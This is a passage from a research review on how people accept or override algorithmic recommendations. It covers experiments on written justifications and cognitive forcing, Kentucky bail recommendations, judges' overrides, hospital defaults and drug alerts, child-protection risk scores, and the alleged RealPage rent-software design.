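Students who had to give reasons adopted far fewer flawed suggestions. Their acceptance of sound ones didn't fall, so the requirement didn't simply make them more suspicious of all suggestions. The small rise in the table could easily be chance.

Signal detection theory can separate these two possibilities. It converts the share of flawed suggestions that people reject and the share of sound ones that they reject into standard deviations on a normal curve. The difference between the two values, called *d*′, measures how well people tell good suggestions from bad. It is zero for somebody who rejects both kinds equally often, whether that person is trusting or suspicious. The averages in the table give a *d*′ of about 0.5 for students who only clicked and about 1.3 for those who wrote reasons. These estimates are rough because they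 use averages across people, but the difference is large.

A third group, of 62 students, used the arrangement that Tao and colleagues consider typical of commercial assistants, which list their suggestions and then offer to apply them all. The first question was whether to accept all, some or none of the suggestions. Because of a configuration error, students who chose "some" could then select at most one suggestion, so only the answers to the first question are usable. In this group, 32 per cent accepted everything, nearly the same as the 31 per cent among students who had to decide on each suggestion separately.

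Tao and colleagues had expected separate decisions to help. Clicking eight times took more effort than clicking once, but it apparently didn't make students think more about the suggestions. If that holds elsewhere, replacing an "accept all" button with individual buttons will slow reviewers down without making them more careful.

Students' most common written justification for accepting a flawed suggestion was a vague endorsement such as "worth adding". Some copied the AI's description of the benefits, and some pasted the same few words into several boxes. Rejections weren't always well founded either. Only 14 students who rejected the invented theory mentioned that it might be false. More said that it didn't fit their argument, and a student who rejects a fabricated source for that reason may accept one that does fit.

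Reasoning may not have caused the improvement. Writing takes time, and people may decide better when they spend longer on a decision, whatever they write. Being asked for a reason may also have led students to suspect that some suggestions were bad. Tao and colleagues argue that suspicion alone would have made students reject more of the good suggestions too, which they didn't. To rule out the effect of time, they propose adding a group that writes something of similar length without evaluating the suggestion.

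Writing reasons also takes time, and the time spent per mistake avoided depends on how often the software is wrong. Going by the medians for students who didn't accept everything, the requirement to write reasons added nearly 3 minutes across eight suggestions. Each student accepted about one fewer flawed suggestion, so avoiding a mistake took about 3 minutes. But half of the suggestions were flawed, far more than students would normally encounter. If only 1 in 20 were flawed and the requirement worked equally well, avoiding a mistake would take about half an hour, which would be worthwhile for a benefits decision but far too long for the wording of an email.

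### Work on one choice and work on both

In the experiment where only overriding required typing, people overrode fewer suggestions, both correct and incorrect. In the other, where accepting and overriding both required a reason, people overrode more of the incorrect suggestions and about as many of the correct ones as without that requirement.

The effort model from the previous section helps explain this. Having to type the correct figure raises the threshold for overriding, so weaker doubts no longer lead to an override. Having to write a reason for either choice adds roughly the same effort to both, so it should leave the threshold unchanged. But it can still affect whether the reviewer forms an opinion at all. Skipping the check saves nearly all of the decision time if accepting takes only a second. A reviewer who has to write a sentence about the suggestion before accepting it must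 read at least part of it, and reading the rest takes only a little longer.

A written reason is therefore a poor safeguard if only people who disagree have to give one, as was the case for the Polish clerks and, according to court filings, for landlords using RealPage's software. It adds work for people who checked the output and found a problem, but not for people who accepted it without looking. Asking everyone for a reason at least prompts people to explain why they are accepting an output. It also gives the organisation a record of why people accepted outputs that later turned out to be wrong.

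The two experiments compared here are very different. In one, paid strangers looked for a figure in a table, and in the other, students revised their own writing. Typing a number is also different work from explaining a decision. A proper test would give the same cases to four groups, with reasons required for overriding, for accepting, for both or for neither. If the explanation above is right, the group that only has to justify accepting should override most often, and the group that only has to justify overriding should override least often. The groups that have to justify both or neither should differ mainly in how well they distinguish right outputs from wrong ones.

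### Judging the case before seeing the advice

Another way to make people think is to have them form their own view before they see the software's answer. Designers call measures like this cognitive forcing. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested several versions, including one that delayed the AI's suggestion and one that showed it only on request, and found that such measures reduced overreliance on the AI. The paper became a standard reference for designers who want to keep people engaged, and Tao and colleagues based their own experiment on the same idea.

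A recent trial with doctors found no such benefit. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI. Half saw the AI's verdict before they heard the recording. The other half gave their own answer first, then saw the verdict and could change their answer. The paper calls all the participants physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students.

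The AI's accuracy fell from 90 per cent in the first ten cases to 60 per cent, then 50 per cent, then zero in the last ten. Participants knew only that it had reached 96 per cent accuracy in earlier tests. In the last ten cases, the researchers also paired each sound with the visual display of a different recording, as another sign that something was wrong.

The participants' accuracy fell with the AI's, from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. Judging first didn't prevent this. In the last block, participants who judged first were right in 52 per cent of cases, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the AI's verdict first. Across all four blocks there was no significant difference between the groups. With 24 people in each group and widely spread scores, the 13-point gap in the last block has a standard error of about 7 points. It is weak evidence that judging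 first does harm, though it is better evidence that any benefit is not large.

People's initial answers, given before they saw the AI's verdict, stayed about equally accurate throughout. In the last block, the AI was always wrong, so its advice couldn't have corrected anyone. People who started with the right answer gave it up for a wrong one. They had already made the effort to form an opinion, and nothing on the screen made it hard to keep, so the software changed their decisions by persuading them.

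Deferring to the AI was more reasonable than it may seem. Suppose a doctor is right in 80 per cent of cases on her own and believes the AI is right in 96 per cent. If their errors are independent, the AI will be right in 86 per cent of the cases where they disagree, so she should usually defer to it. Forming her opinion first doesn't change this calculation, but the number of disagreements should. She and the AI would disagree in about 22 per cent of cases on those figures, but in 80 per cent if the AI were always wrong.

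Only six of the 48 participants mentioned declining reliability after the experiment, and 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. Those who judged first were no better at noticing the decline, although each had repeatedly seen the AI contradict them. Their confidence in their own first answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI, even though those answers were as good as before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively conclude that the reported 96 per cent led participants to doubt themselves rather than the system.

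People failed to keep this count, but a program could do it easily. If reviewers record an answer before they see the software's, the system can show them or their supervisors how often the two differ, and alert them when the rate rises sharply. The trial didn't test such a system, but one would make the first answer useful even if recording it doesn't improve the decision at hand.

The trial doesn't refute the earlier results on cognitive forcing. It covers one narrow task, and the AI's performance always declined in the same order, so tiredness or practice could have affected the results. Participants had no patient in front of them and no other clinical information. But forcing people to form a view only helps if they rely on it when it matters, and a high advertised accuracy gives them a reason not to.

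### When people reject good advice

Participants in the heart-sound trial also made the opposite mistake and relied on the AI too little. In the first block the AI was right in 90 per cent of cases, but the participants who could use its advice were right in only 81 per cent, so they would have done better by accepting all of it. Work on this problem goes back at least to experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues (2015), who found that people tend to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if it does better than humans overall.

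People may also reject advice because of how accepting it would look. In an experiment reported in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025), 220 people in the United States identified the objects in 50 blurred pictures. For each picture, they gave an answer, saw the AI's recommendation and could then switch to it. The researcher would later pick one round at random and pay a $5 bonus if the final answer was correct, so participants had a financial reason to use the AI where it would help.

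All participants had to join a video call of a minute or two at the end to learn whether they had won. Half knew in advance that the caller, a stranger, would also tell them how often they had switched to the AI's answer and how this compared with the average. The comparison did not affect their pay, but the people who expected it switched less often, by 4.5 percentage points or about a tenth. Their accuracy was 2.7 points lower, and they were 55 per cent more likely to say that the call made them uncomfortable.

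Almog's experiment attached scrutiny to accepting the software's answer, whereas a weekly list of overrides sent to a supervisor attaches it to disagreeing. Both can distort decisions, and the direction depends partly on what the record makes visible. People may also worry about looking lazy in one workplace and hostile to new technology in another. An organisation that wants to encourage independent judgement could start monitoring how often staff agree with the software, but Almog's experiment suggests that some would respond by rejecting advice they believe to be right. Reviewing a random sample of decisions for correctness would avoid rewarding either agreement or disagreement as such.

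The experiment probably understates the effect in some ways, because people who disliked the idea of a video call could decline to take part, and because colleagues people see every day presumably matter more than a stranger on a screen. It probably overstates the effect in other ways, because few workplaces tell people in advance that somebody will discuss their use of AI with them individually as soon as they finish a task. Almog found a stronger effect among minority participants than among white ones, but with a sample of 220, the groups were rather small for such a comparison.

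Experience can turn people against good recommendations too. Roth and colleagues had 165 people choose between two options 100 times. The computer had pre-selected one of them and labelled it as the recommended default. For some participants, the default was always slightly better. For the others, the alternative gave 1 point more in nine rounds out of ten and 10 points less in the tenth, so they would lose an average of a tenth of a point per round by rejecting the default. Everyone saw both options' payoffs after each round.

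At the start, participants kept the default about 90 per cent of the time. In the group whose default protected them from rare losses, the rate fell to 38 per cent by the third round and averaged 33 per cent over the whole experiment. In the group whose default was always better, it averaged 89 per cent. The better option changed sides at random, so people who ignored the label would have kept the default half the time. The first group kept it less often than that because they were using the recommendation as a guide to what to avoid.

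Roth and colleagues explain this by supposing that people rely on a handful of past cases. If a loss occurs in one case out of ten, a sample of five cases has only a 41 per cent chance of including one, so in most samples rejecting the default looks like the better policy. The same could happen with software that recommends precautions, such as an extra medical test or a second look at a payment. The precaution is usually unnecessary, so a reviewer who learns from recent cases may start to override it, and will seem to be right until the rare bad case arrives. A rule that makes overriding harder could protect people from this predictable mistake.

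But this required prompt feedback on both options, which many reviewers never get, such as a doctor who decides against a biopsy. Without that feedback, nothing reduces the initial inclination to accept, which was strong even in this experiment.

### What short tasks leave out

In these experiments, the AI was wrong in four of the seven cases that counted in the emissions task, half of the writing suggestions and 20 of the 40 heart sounds. The researchers needed errors to be this common to learn anything from short sessions. If only 3 per cent of the emissions figures had been wrong, each worker would have had to check 133 of them to encounter four errors. At 48 seconds per table, the average for the last seven, that would have taken about an hour and three quarters.

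The effort model predicts that a small obstacle does the most damage when the software is so rarely wrong that reviewers stop checking it. Experiments with high error rates do not test this situation, so the modest effect of the extra typing in the emissions task is not a good estimate of how a similar requirement would affect people who supervise reliable software.

The burdens were also mild. Workers typed one number, students wrote a few words, and nobody could be disciplined or sued over a bad override. The experiments only compared a requirement with no requirement, so they can't show how the override rate changes as a form gets longer. A second minute of work may matter much less than the first, or people may tolerate a certain amount of work and stop overriding altogether beyond it.

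The participants' experience also differed from that of most reviewers. The online workers in the emissions task had completed a median of 523 small paid jobs but had no special knowledge of emissions accounting. In the heart-sound trial, fewer than a quarter of participants were experienced physicians. Experts might catch more of the difficult errors that the online workers missed. They might also be more willing to defend their opinion, or less patient about having to fill in an explanation box.

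These effects could grow or shrink with longer use. Beck and colleagues suspect that supplying corrections would burden people more in a longer task than it did over ten tables. The benefit of written reasons may fade, since some students were already pasting the same phrase into every box during a single class exercise. An employee who fills in hundreds of these boxes each month has a much stronger incentive to reuse stock phrases, which take no more thought than a click.

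## Field studies in courts, hospitals and child protection

Bail is the set of conditions on which a court releases someone awaiting trial. After an arrest in Kentucky, a court officer interviews the defendant and phones a judge within 24 hours, and the judge decides in a few minutes whether the defendant must pay money to leave jail. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, describes a man who couldn't pay bail of $7,500 and spent 83 days in jail before his trial. Kentucky's judges are elected and can lose office over a release that ends badly, so their bail decisions carry a personal risk that is absent from online experiments.

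### The same score with and without a recommendation

From March 2011 to June 2013, the officers used one unchanged checklist of 12 yes-or-no questions to predict whether a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again. For example, an earlier case that was still pending added 7 points, and a prior felony conviction added 1. Totals of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. The judge heard the level but not the points.

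In June 2011, a new state law used these levels to advise judges not to require money bail from low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. It gave no advice about high-risk ones. A judge who disagreed had to give a reason, but a few words on the phone, such as "flight risk", were enough.

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses this change to test whether recommendations influence judges only by informing them or also by protecting them from blame. Suppose the officer says that a defendant is a moderate risk. If the officer adds that the law recommends release without money bail for all moderate risks, the judge learns nothing more about this defendant. So if recommendations worked only by informing judges, the new law should have changed nothing. If they also protect judges from blame, judges should have become more lenient below the cut-off of 14 points but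 not above it.

This protection differs from the penalty for failed overrides in the blame model described earlier. Overriding the Kentucky recommendation meant demanding money bail, and judges had little reason to fear blame for being too strict. The law could make leniency safer, because a judge whose released defendant committed a crime could blame the legislature. Albright cites reports that judges in New York City routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to.

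### How large the effect was

Albright compares cases just below and just above the cut-off, because a plain before-and-after comparison would pick up anything else that changed in 2011. Defendants with 13 and 14 points had nearly the same predicted risk, but after June 2011 only those with 13 came with a recommendation. Judges also heard "moderate" for defendants with 13 points and "high" for those with 14, and fewer of the defendants with 13 had a prior felony conviction. Both of these differences existed before the law, so Albright subtracts the earlier gap in leniency between the two groups from the later one.

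| Gap in the rate of bail without money, in percentage points | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between moderate and high risk, where the new recommendation ends | 6.5 | 12.7 | 6.2 |
| Between low and moderate risk, with the same recommendation on both sides | 7.9 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

Some of the 6.2 points may come from judges hearing the risk level more often, because officers and judges could leave it out of their conversation before the law but had to discuss it afterwards. The second row helps estimate how many. At the line between low and moderate risk, only the level differs, and the gap before the law was about 80 per cent of the gap afterwards. Albright infers that judges had already been using risk levels in about 80 per cent of cases. If so, the more frequent mention of levels explains at most 1.6 of the 6.2 points, which leaves 4.6 to 6.2 points for the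 recommendation.

Only 16 per cent of defendants with 14 points received bail without money, so the recommendation made leniency 30 to 40 per cent more likely in marginal cases. Earlier versions of the paper gave 40 or 50 per cent. The current range allows for uncertainty about how often judges used the risk levels, but not for sampling error. The data cover less than three months before the law, so the estimates for that period are noisy, and the 2-point change in the second row could be due to chance. The share of cases in which judges used the levels could be quite far from 80 per cent.

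Other comparisons support the same conclusion. Bail without money rose by about 15 percentage points among all low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, from 31 per cent, with no similar rise among high-risk defendants. Albright also looks at people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors. A judge could hardly have learned anything new about them from the label "low risk", yet their rate of bail without money also rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 per cent.

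The study provides strong evidence that something other than information changed these decisions, but weaker evidence that the cause was blame. Some judges may have followed the recommendation because they thought they should respect the legislature's wishes. The law also required judges to give a reason for overriding the recommendation but not for accepting it. Saying "flight risk" takes a second, so the effort can't have mattered much, but having to justify a decision aloud may have made some judges reconsider it. The data can't separate these explanations. They also concern a recommendation written into a statute, which probably protects a judge from blame better than a private software company's recommendation would.

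Albright cites two studies with similar results. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) examined mistakes in calculating sentencing guidelines and found that when a mistake made the recommended sentence too high or too low, the actual sentence shifted in the same direction. David Hausman found that the US immigration authority released half as many people after its software stopped recommending release. The risk predictions changed at the same time, so the change in recommendations may not explain the whole drop.

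### Why so few more people left jail

The Kentucky law was meant to shrink the jail population, and it mostly failed at this. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculate that the release rate for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendation. Instead, it rose by 4 points, from 63 to 67 per cent, and within a couple of years it was lower than before the law.

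This is compatible with Albright's result because the two studies measure different things. Albright measures whether the judge demanded money, while the release rate also counts people who paid. If bail without money rose by 15 points and releases by only 4, most of the defendants who benefited would probably have got out anyway by paying, so the change saved them money but did little to reduce the number in jail. The comparison between the studies is rough, since Albright leaves out some offences and looks only at the first bail decision in each case. Comparing cases on two sides of a cut-off also can't show whether judges later became harsher towards everyone.

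Most judges still overrode the recommendation most of the time. According to Stevenson and Doleac, the median Kentucky judge released only 37 per cent of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, while some judges released more than 70 per cent this way and others almost none. A defendant's chance of benefiting from the recommendation therefore depended heavily on which judge took the phone call.

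Virginia had a similar experience when it adopted a sentencing tool statewide in 2002. The tool was meant to identify the lowest-risk quarter of non-violent offenders so that judges could give them probation or another lighter sentence. The share of eligible offenders who received a lighter sentence went from 34 to 33 per cent. The median judge followed the tool's advice to be lenient in about 40 per cent of cases, the strictest in about 20 per cent and the most lenient in nearly 70. Stevenson and Doleac mention that some judges may have wanted to follow the advice but had nowhere to send offenders, although judges also followed it at low rates in many of the state's most populous counties.

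Their main explanation is that voters and legislators punish judges for visible mistakes. A recommendation gives judges some protection from blame, but perhaps not enough for a judge who will soon face an election. They contrast this with New Jersey, where the governor appoints judges and the jail population fell sharply after a reform that included risk scores. That reform also changed many other things, so the comparison can't show how much the method of selecting judges mattered.

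### Who benefited from the recommendation

Kentucky defendants with the same score received the same recommendation, but judges did not follow it equally often for Black and white defendants. Albright (2024) estimates, in an earlier version of the paper, that the law raised the rate of bail that required no money by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the law, the two groups had received such bail about equally often at low and moderate risk, but afterwards there was a gap of about 10 points.

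Black defendants had higher scores on average, so there would have been a gap of 3.3 points across all risk levels even if judges had always followed the recommendation. The actual gap was 9.3 points.

Most of the difference arose between judges. Black people make up less than 5 per cent of defendants in over half of Kentucky's counties, and more than 30 per cent in a handful. When Albright allows the response to the law to vary by judge, the racial difference shrinks by three quarters and is no longer statistically significant. Judges whose share of Black defendants was 10 points higher responded to the recommendation about 4 points less. The remaining difference may be chance, but the data are too noisy to rule out that some judges also treated their own Black and white defendants differently.

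Albright suggests that a recommendation may give judges less political cover in racially mixed counties. These counties also differ in other ways, perhaps including crime rates and voters' views, so this is one possible explanation. Whatever the cause, because the recommendation was easy to override, judges could again follow their existing habits, which happened to be stricter where more of the defendants were Black.

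A randomised trial elsewhere found much less influence. A judge received the Public Safety Assessment, a risk tool that dozens of American counties use, in randomly chosen cases. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) found in preliminary data that the tool had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. The data also gave hints that it made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men it classed as risky, so the small average effect may hide changes in both directions. The trial also differs from Albright's study because it compared decisions made with the whole assessment to decisions made without it.

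### How the overrides turned out

None of this shows whether the judges were right to disagree. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined this question in a large mid-Atlantic city, using 37,855 cases and 62 judges between 2016 and early 2020. Software gave each defendant a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of a new arrest, and another for the risk of missing court. It recommended detention if the new-arrest score was 6, which happened in about 16 per cent of cases, and release otherwise. The judges could override the recommendation for any reason.

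The software's recommendations influenced judges. The release rate dropped by nearly 14 percentage points at the threshold where the recommendation switched from release to detention. But judges overrode 18 per cent of recommendations overall, including 12 per cent of those to release and 54 per cent of those to detain.

Some of these overrides may have occurred because a judge wanted to release more or fewer people than the software's designers did, so Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with the software at the same release rate. If a judge releases 80 per cent of her defendants, they compare her results with what would have happened if the court had released the 80 per cent with the lowest scores. She picks better than the software if fewer of her released defendants miss court or are arrested again.

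The software would have released some defendants whom the judge detained, and nobody knows whether they would have committed misconduct. The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random within a shift, so different judges saw similar defendants. If a judge released nearly everyone below a certain score, the misconduct rate among those released is roughly the rate for that whole group. Where no judge was that lenient, Angelova and colleagues measure how misconduct changes from stricter to more lenient judges and extend this trend to the point where a judge would release everybody.

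The study found that judges' overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent, compared with the software at the same release rate. About 90 per cent of judges did worse than the software, and the other 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent of judges did no better than if they had overridden the software at random.

The better and worse judges overrode the software about equally often, at similar scores and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They differed in how they used facts that the software ignored. The worse judges gave too much weight to an address in another state and too little to warnings court staff had noted in the file, such as a threat to a victim. They also detained more low-risk people after hearing a case in which another defendant had committed a serious violent crime while on release. In a survey, the better judges attached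 more importance to mental health, drug use and money problems, and the worse ones to demographic factors such as race. The better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, treats this explanation of the better judges' success as suggestive because the sample is small. Ten per cent of 62 judges is about six people, and Angelova and colleagues say their estimates are generally too imprecise to identify which individuals did well. The standard of success is also narrow, since it counts only missed court dates and new arrests, which are all the law in that city lets judges consider. A judge who released a low-paid parent partly to protect a job would count as unskilled. The results were similar for different kinds of misconduct and different groups of defendants, so the narrow standard is less likely to explain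 the whole gap.

Results in other professions are mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite one study in which hiring managers who often overrode a test's recommendations made worse hires, and another in which many doctors' departures from guidelines for an irregular heartbeat were no better than random. But doctors and their close relatives are less likely than other patients to follow guidelines on medication, perhaps because they know more.

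If the findings from the city are right, making overrides harder would have reduced misconduct on average, but it would also have lost what the best judges contributed. The study provides no evidence that requiring a written reason or a supervisor's approval would deter bad overrides more than good ones. A judge alarmed by a violent case the day before may be confident in her decision and willing to fill in a form.

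### Strong influence and frequent overrides

Judges can respond strongly to a recommendation that they mostly reject. In Kentucky, defendants with 13 points were just inside the range where the law recommended leniency. Before the law, 18 per cent of them received bail without money. Albright's broader comparison, which includes any effect of hearing the risk level more often, suggests that the law added about 10 percentage points. Out of 100 such defendants, then, 18 would have received it anyway, about 10 received it because of the law and about 72 still had to pay. Judges therefore overrode the recommendation in about 72 per cent of cases, even though the law appears to have increased leniency by more than half.

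A recommendation changes the decision only for people whom the judge was already close to releasing. She still demands money bail from those she considers clearly dangerous, and she would have been lenient with the rest anyway. For the same reason, a low override rate can overstate the software's influence. Judges in one mid-Atlantic city accepted 88 per cent of recommendations to release, but they would have released most of those people without the software.

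Override rates also depend on what researchers count as an override. Angelova and colleagues count defendants as released if they paid their bail and as detained if they couldn't. If the software recommended detention and the judge set a high bail that the defendant's family managed to pay, the case counted as an override. Some of the 54 per cent may therefore reflect what families could afford more than what judges thought of the software. The 14-point drop, unlike Albright's estimate, combines the effect of the recommendation with that of the score, because the score shown to the judge rises from 5 to 6 at the same point where the recommendation changes.

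The high rate of overrides towards release also fits poorly with the theory that fear of blame drives these decisions. A judge who fears blame should be most reluctant to release someone the software recommended detaining, yet the judges did this far more often than the reverse. The law there told them to release the great majority of defendants, which may have outweighed the fear of bad publicity. So the burden of overriding can matter in marginal cases, while a judge's own views and legal duties decide most of the rest.

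### Defaults and alerts in hospitals

Doctors often have weaker views than judges about what the software proposes, and when their views are weak, a default can determine the outcome in nearly every case. *Generic Medication Prescription Rates After Health System–Wide Redesign of Default Options Within the Electronic Health Record* (Patel, Day and colleagues, 2016) reports what happened when the prescribing software at the University of Pennsylvania's hospitals and clinics began to substitute the generic version of a drug unless the doctor ticked a box to insist on the brand. The share of generic prescriptions rose from 75.3 to 98.4 per cent.

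Kentucky judges kept overriding their recommendation most of the time, while the doctors almost stopped overriding the generic default, even though ticking a box takes about as little effort as saying "flight risk" on the phone. The most likely reason is that few doctors objected to generic drugs. Many had probably typed the brand name because it was the one they remembered. The study compares prescriptions before and after the change, so it can't fully rule out other influences, though it is hard to think of one that would change so many prescriptions at once. The default moved real authority over the choice of brand to whoever designed the form, and most patients were no worse off.

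Drug safety alerts have the opposite problem. An alert appears after the doctor has entered an order, for instance because two drugs may interact. The doctor can dismiss it with a click and the order goes through. Following the software's advice takes more work, because the doctor has to think again, choose another drug and perhaps phone a colleague. A review by van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of such alerts.

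Many of these overrides are sensible. A doctor learns nothing useful from a warning about two drugs that a patient has taken together for years. But if most warnings are like that, doctors have little reason to read the next one carefully, and they may override an important one. Fewer and more relevant alerts would help. Making every alert harder to dismiss would also slow doctors down on the useless ones.

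*Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) reports a trial of an alert that was very hard to dismiss. The alert concerned an antibiotic that can cause dangerous bleeding in patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner. The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals to receive the alert or follow normal practice. They counted a response as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 57 per cent of the 194 alerts, compared with 13.5 per cent of 148 cases in the other group.

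The trial ended early because the alert had delayed urgently needed treatment for four patients, about one for every 50 alerts. Two had to wait for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. The main outcome was what clinicians ordered, not how many patients bled, so the trial can't show whether the alert did more harm than good. It does show that a strong obstacle can change behaviour a great deal and still be a bad design, because it also stops clinicians who have a good reason to go ahead. A hard stop suits orders that are practically never right, such as a tenfold overdose. For a combination that some patients urgently need, clinicians must have a quick way to override the alert, even if that lets more unwise orders through.

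### Wrong scores in child protection

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, gave researchers a rare chance to see what staff do when scores are wrong. The county's hotline workers take calls about suspected child abuse and neglect and decide which ones the county should investigate. Software shows them a risk score from 1 to 20 for each report. For the highest scores, an investigation is the default, and workers need a supervisor's approval to close the case.

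For a time, the software calculated some of these scores from incorrect data. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) worked out the correct scores and compared them with those the workers had seen. The workers' decisions had changed after the county introduced the tool, so they weren't ignoring it. But they followed it less often when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it.

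The Allegheny workers could do this because, besides the score, they had the caller's allegations and could look up the family's history in the county's records. The participants in the heart-sound experiment had only a recording and a misleading display to check the AI's output against. The Allegheny workers also didn't need to realise that the software was faulty, because someone who gives some weight to her own reading of a case will disagree more often with a score that doesn't fit the facts.

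The fault was accidental, so the cases with wrong scores may have differed in other ways that led workers to depart from the tool. Workers followed wrong scores less often, but that doesn't mean they caught all of them. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that any approval requirement makes staff accept the software's output automatically. The Polish clerks also worried about supervisors, but they mostly had no time to look into a case and feared being questioned long afterwards. In Allegheny County, the supervisor considered the objection while the case was still open, and a worker who had just spoken to the caller could give the supervisor concrete information.

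## Court filings and official inquiries

RealPage is a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. The US government alleges that the company kept landlords close to the recommended rents partly by involving supervisors when someone disagreed with a recommendation. Allegheny County also involved supervisors in disagreements over its highest risk scores.

The Justice Department and several states filed an antitrust suit against RealPage in August 2024 and added six landlords as defendants in January 2025. Their amended complaint, *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), alleges that competing landlords gave private data on rents and occupancy to one program, which used the data to recommend prices to their rivals. It also alleges that the landlords agreed to use the program to align their prices. The design of the screen matters mainly to this second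 claim, because landlords who can easily ignore a recommendation are more likely to be setting their own rents. RealPage settled without a trial and without admitting anything, so the following account of its software remains an allegation.

### Accepting in bulk, rejecting one at a time

The complaint mainly concerns two products, YieldStar and its successor, AI Revenue Management. Every night, the software calculates a recommended rent for each floor plan, meaning a group of similar flats in a building. The next morning, the landlord's property manager can accept the recommendation, keep the previous day's rent or enter a different figure. She can accept all the recommendations at once but has to reject them one by one.

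A manager who rejects a recommended price must write what RealPage calls "specific business commentary" each time. RealPage tells managers that the reason must be something the model can't account for, such as nearby construction or renovations in the building, and that preferring another price isn't enough.

These rules also require a manager to justify keeping yesterday's rent. In a building with eight floor plans, she would have to write eight explanations to leave every rent unchanged but could raise all eight with one bulk acceptance.

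Managers have until 9:30 a.m. to review the recommendations. A RealPage employee called a pricing advisor then reads the rejections and the reasons for them. The advisor approves the agreed prices within an hour and takes any dispute to the landlord's regional manager, who is typically the property manager's boss. For example, if a property manager wants to lower a rent that the software recommends raising, the advisor stops the process and contacts the property manager's superior. Some landlords employ their own revenue managers instead of using RealPage's advisors, but these employees must first take a multi-day RealPage course and pass an exam.

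Landlords who use the advisory service also agree to judge the software by revenue growth instead of occupancy, and to adjust leasing agents' commissions to match. A manager therefore gains less from a good override. If she lowers a rent to fill an empty flat, the benefit appears first in occupancy, which is no longer the official measure of success.

Some of this could have a reasonable purpose. Landlords can learn from a written reason about local conditions that the model missed, and they may want a check on employees who cut rents to fill flats quickly. According to the complaint, one client valued the escalation process because it stopped managers from acting on emotion. The regional manager who settles a dispute also works for the landlord, so part of the property manager's real authority moves up to her own head office rather than to RealPage.

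The advisor contacts the regional manager only if the property manager disagrees with the software. If the property manager accepts a rent that is far too high, nobody has to explain it. The students in Tao and colleagues' experiment had to justify acceptances too.

### From zero to "accept all recommendations"

The auto-accept setting removed even the morning review for recommended changes within set limits, which by default were 3 per cent a day and 8 per cent a week. The software could raise a rent of $2,000 to $2,060 by the next day and to $2,160 within a week without anyone approving it. Landlords could change the limits or turn the feature off. They could also choose partial auto-accept, which moved the rent as far as the limit allowed when a recommendation exceeded it.

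RealPage told staff in internal guidance to confirm that auto-accept was on when a new client started. A training document described building enough trust that clients would eventually let the feature run "with very wide parameters", which it explained as "accept all recommendations". If a landlord didn't want auto-accept, advisors were supposed to suggest turning it on with limits of 0 per cent, so that it would never accept a change.

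With its limits set at 0 per cent, auto-accept has no effect on rents. According to the Department of Justice, the purpose of this setting was to have the feature already turned on, so that advisors only had to persuade the client to widen the limits. This probably makes each later step easier, because raising a limit from 0 to 2 per cent looks like a minor adjustment, while handing part of the pricing to software looks like a decision for senior management.

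Competitors sometimes knew each other's settings. In January 2018, the head of revenue management at the landlord Willow Bridge asked her counterpart at Greystar, a competitor, how Greystar used auto-accept. The Greystar director sent back the company's standard daily and weekly limits and the days on which it used the feature. Someone who knows these settings can estimate how quickly a rival's rents will follow the software's recommendations.

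Internal documents are much better evidence of intent than the design of a screen. An awkward rejection process can result from carelessness or from a developer's wish to collect feedback. Training staff to widen the limits until clients accept everything shows that RealPage wanted less human review. It doesn't show that the company wanted landlords to charge rents it knew to be wrong for them. A company that believed its prices were better than a property manager's might have written the same manual. The documents also don't show how many managers accepted prices because rejecting them took extra work.

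The plaintiffs also chose which sentences to quote. In one passage, they say a complaining client remarked that the design was persuading people to take the recommendations, "almost like we made it hard to do anything but". The word "we" would be more natural from someone at RealPage. The client may have been quoting an employee or imagining the company's point of view, but a reader can't tell without the full message.

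The RealPage documents became public because the government had reason to investigate a company that, by its own estimate, controlled at least 80 per cent of its market. Smaller, more careful or less harmful vendors seldom have to hand over their training manuals. The case is therefore weak evidence of how common such practices are, but investigators can use it to work out what to look for elsewhere.

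### How the definition makes the acceptance rate

RealPage counts a recommendation as accepted if the final rent for the floor plan is within 1 per cent of the recommended rent. By this definition, landlords across the country accepted an average of 40 to 50 per cent of recommendations for new leases between January 2017 and June 2023. Renters who brought private lawsuits against RealPage claimed that the rate was 80 to 90 per cent. The government's figures show that the rate depends heavily on how acceptance is defined.

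| Final rent counts as accepted if it is | Share of final rents | Range for a recommendation of $2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Within 1% of the recommendation | 40–50% | $1,980 to $2,020 |
| Within 2.5% | Nearly 60% | $1,950 to $2,050 |
| Within 5% | More than 85% | $1,900 to $2,100 |

With a margin of 5 per cent, the government's figure falls within the range the renters claimed. The two sides could therefore be describing much the same behaviour, although the renters may have used a different definition.

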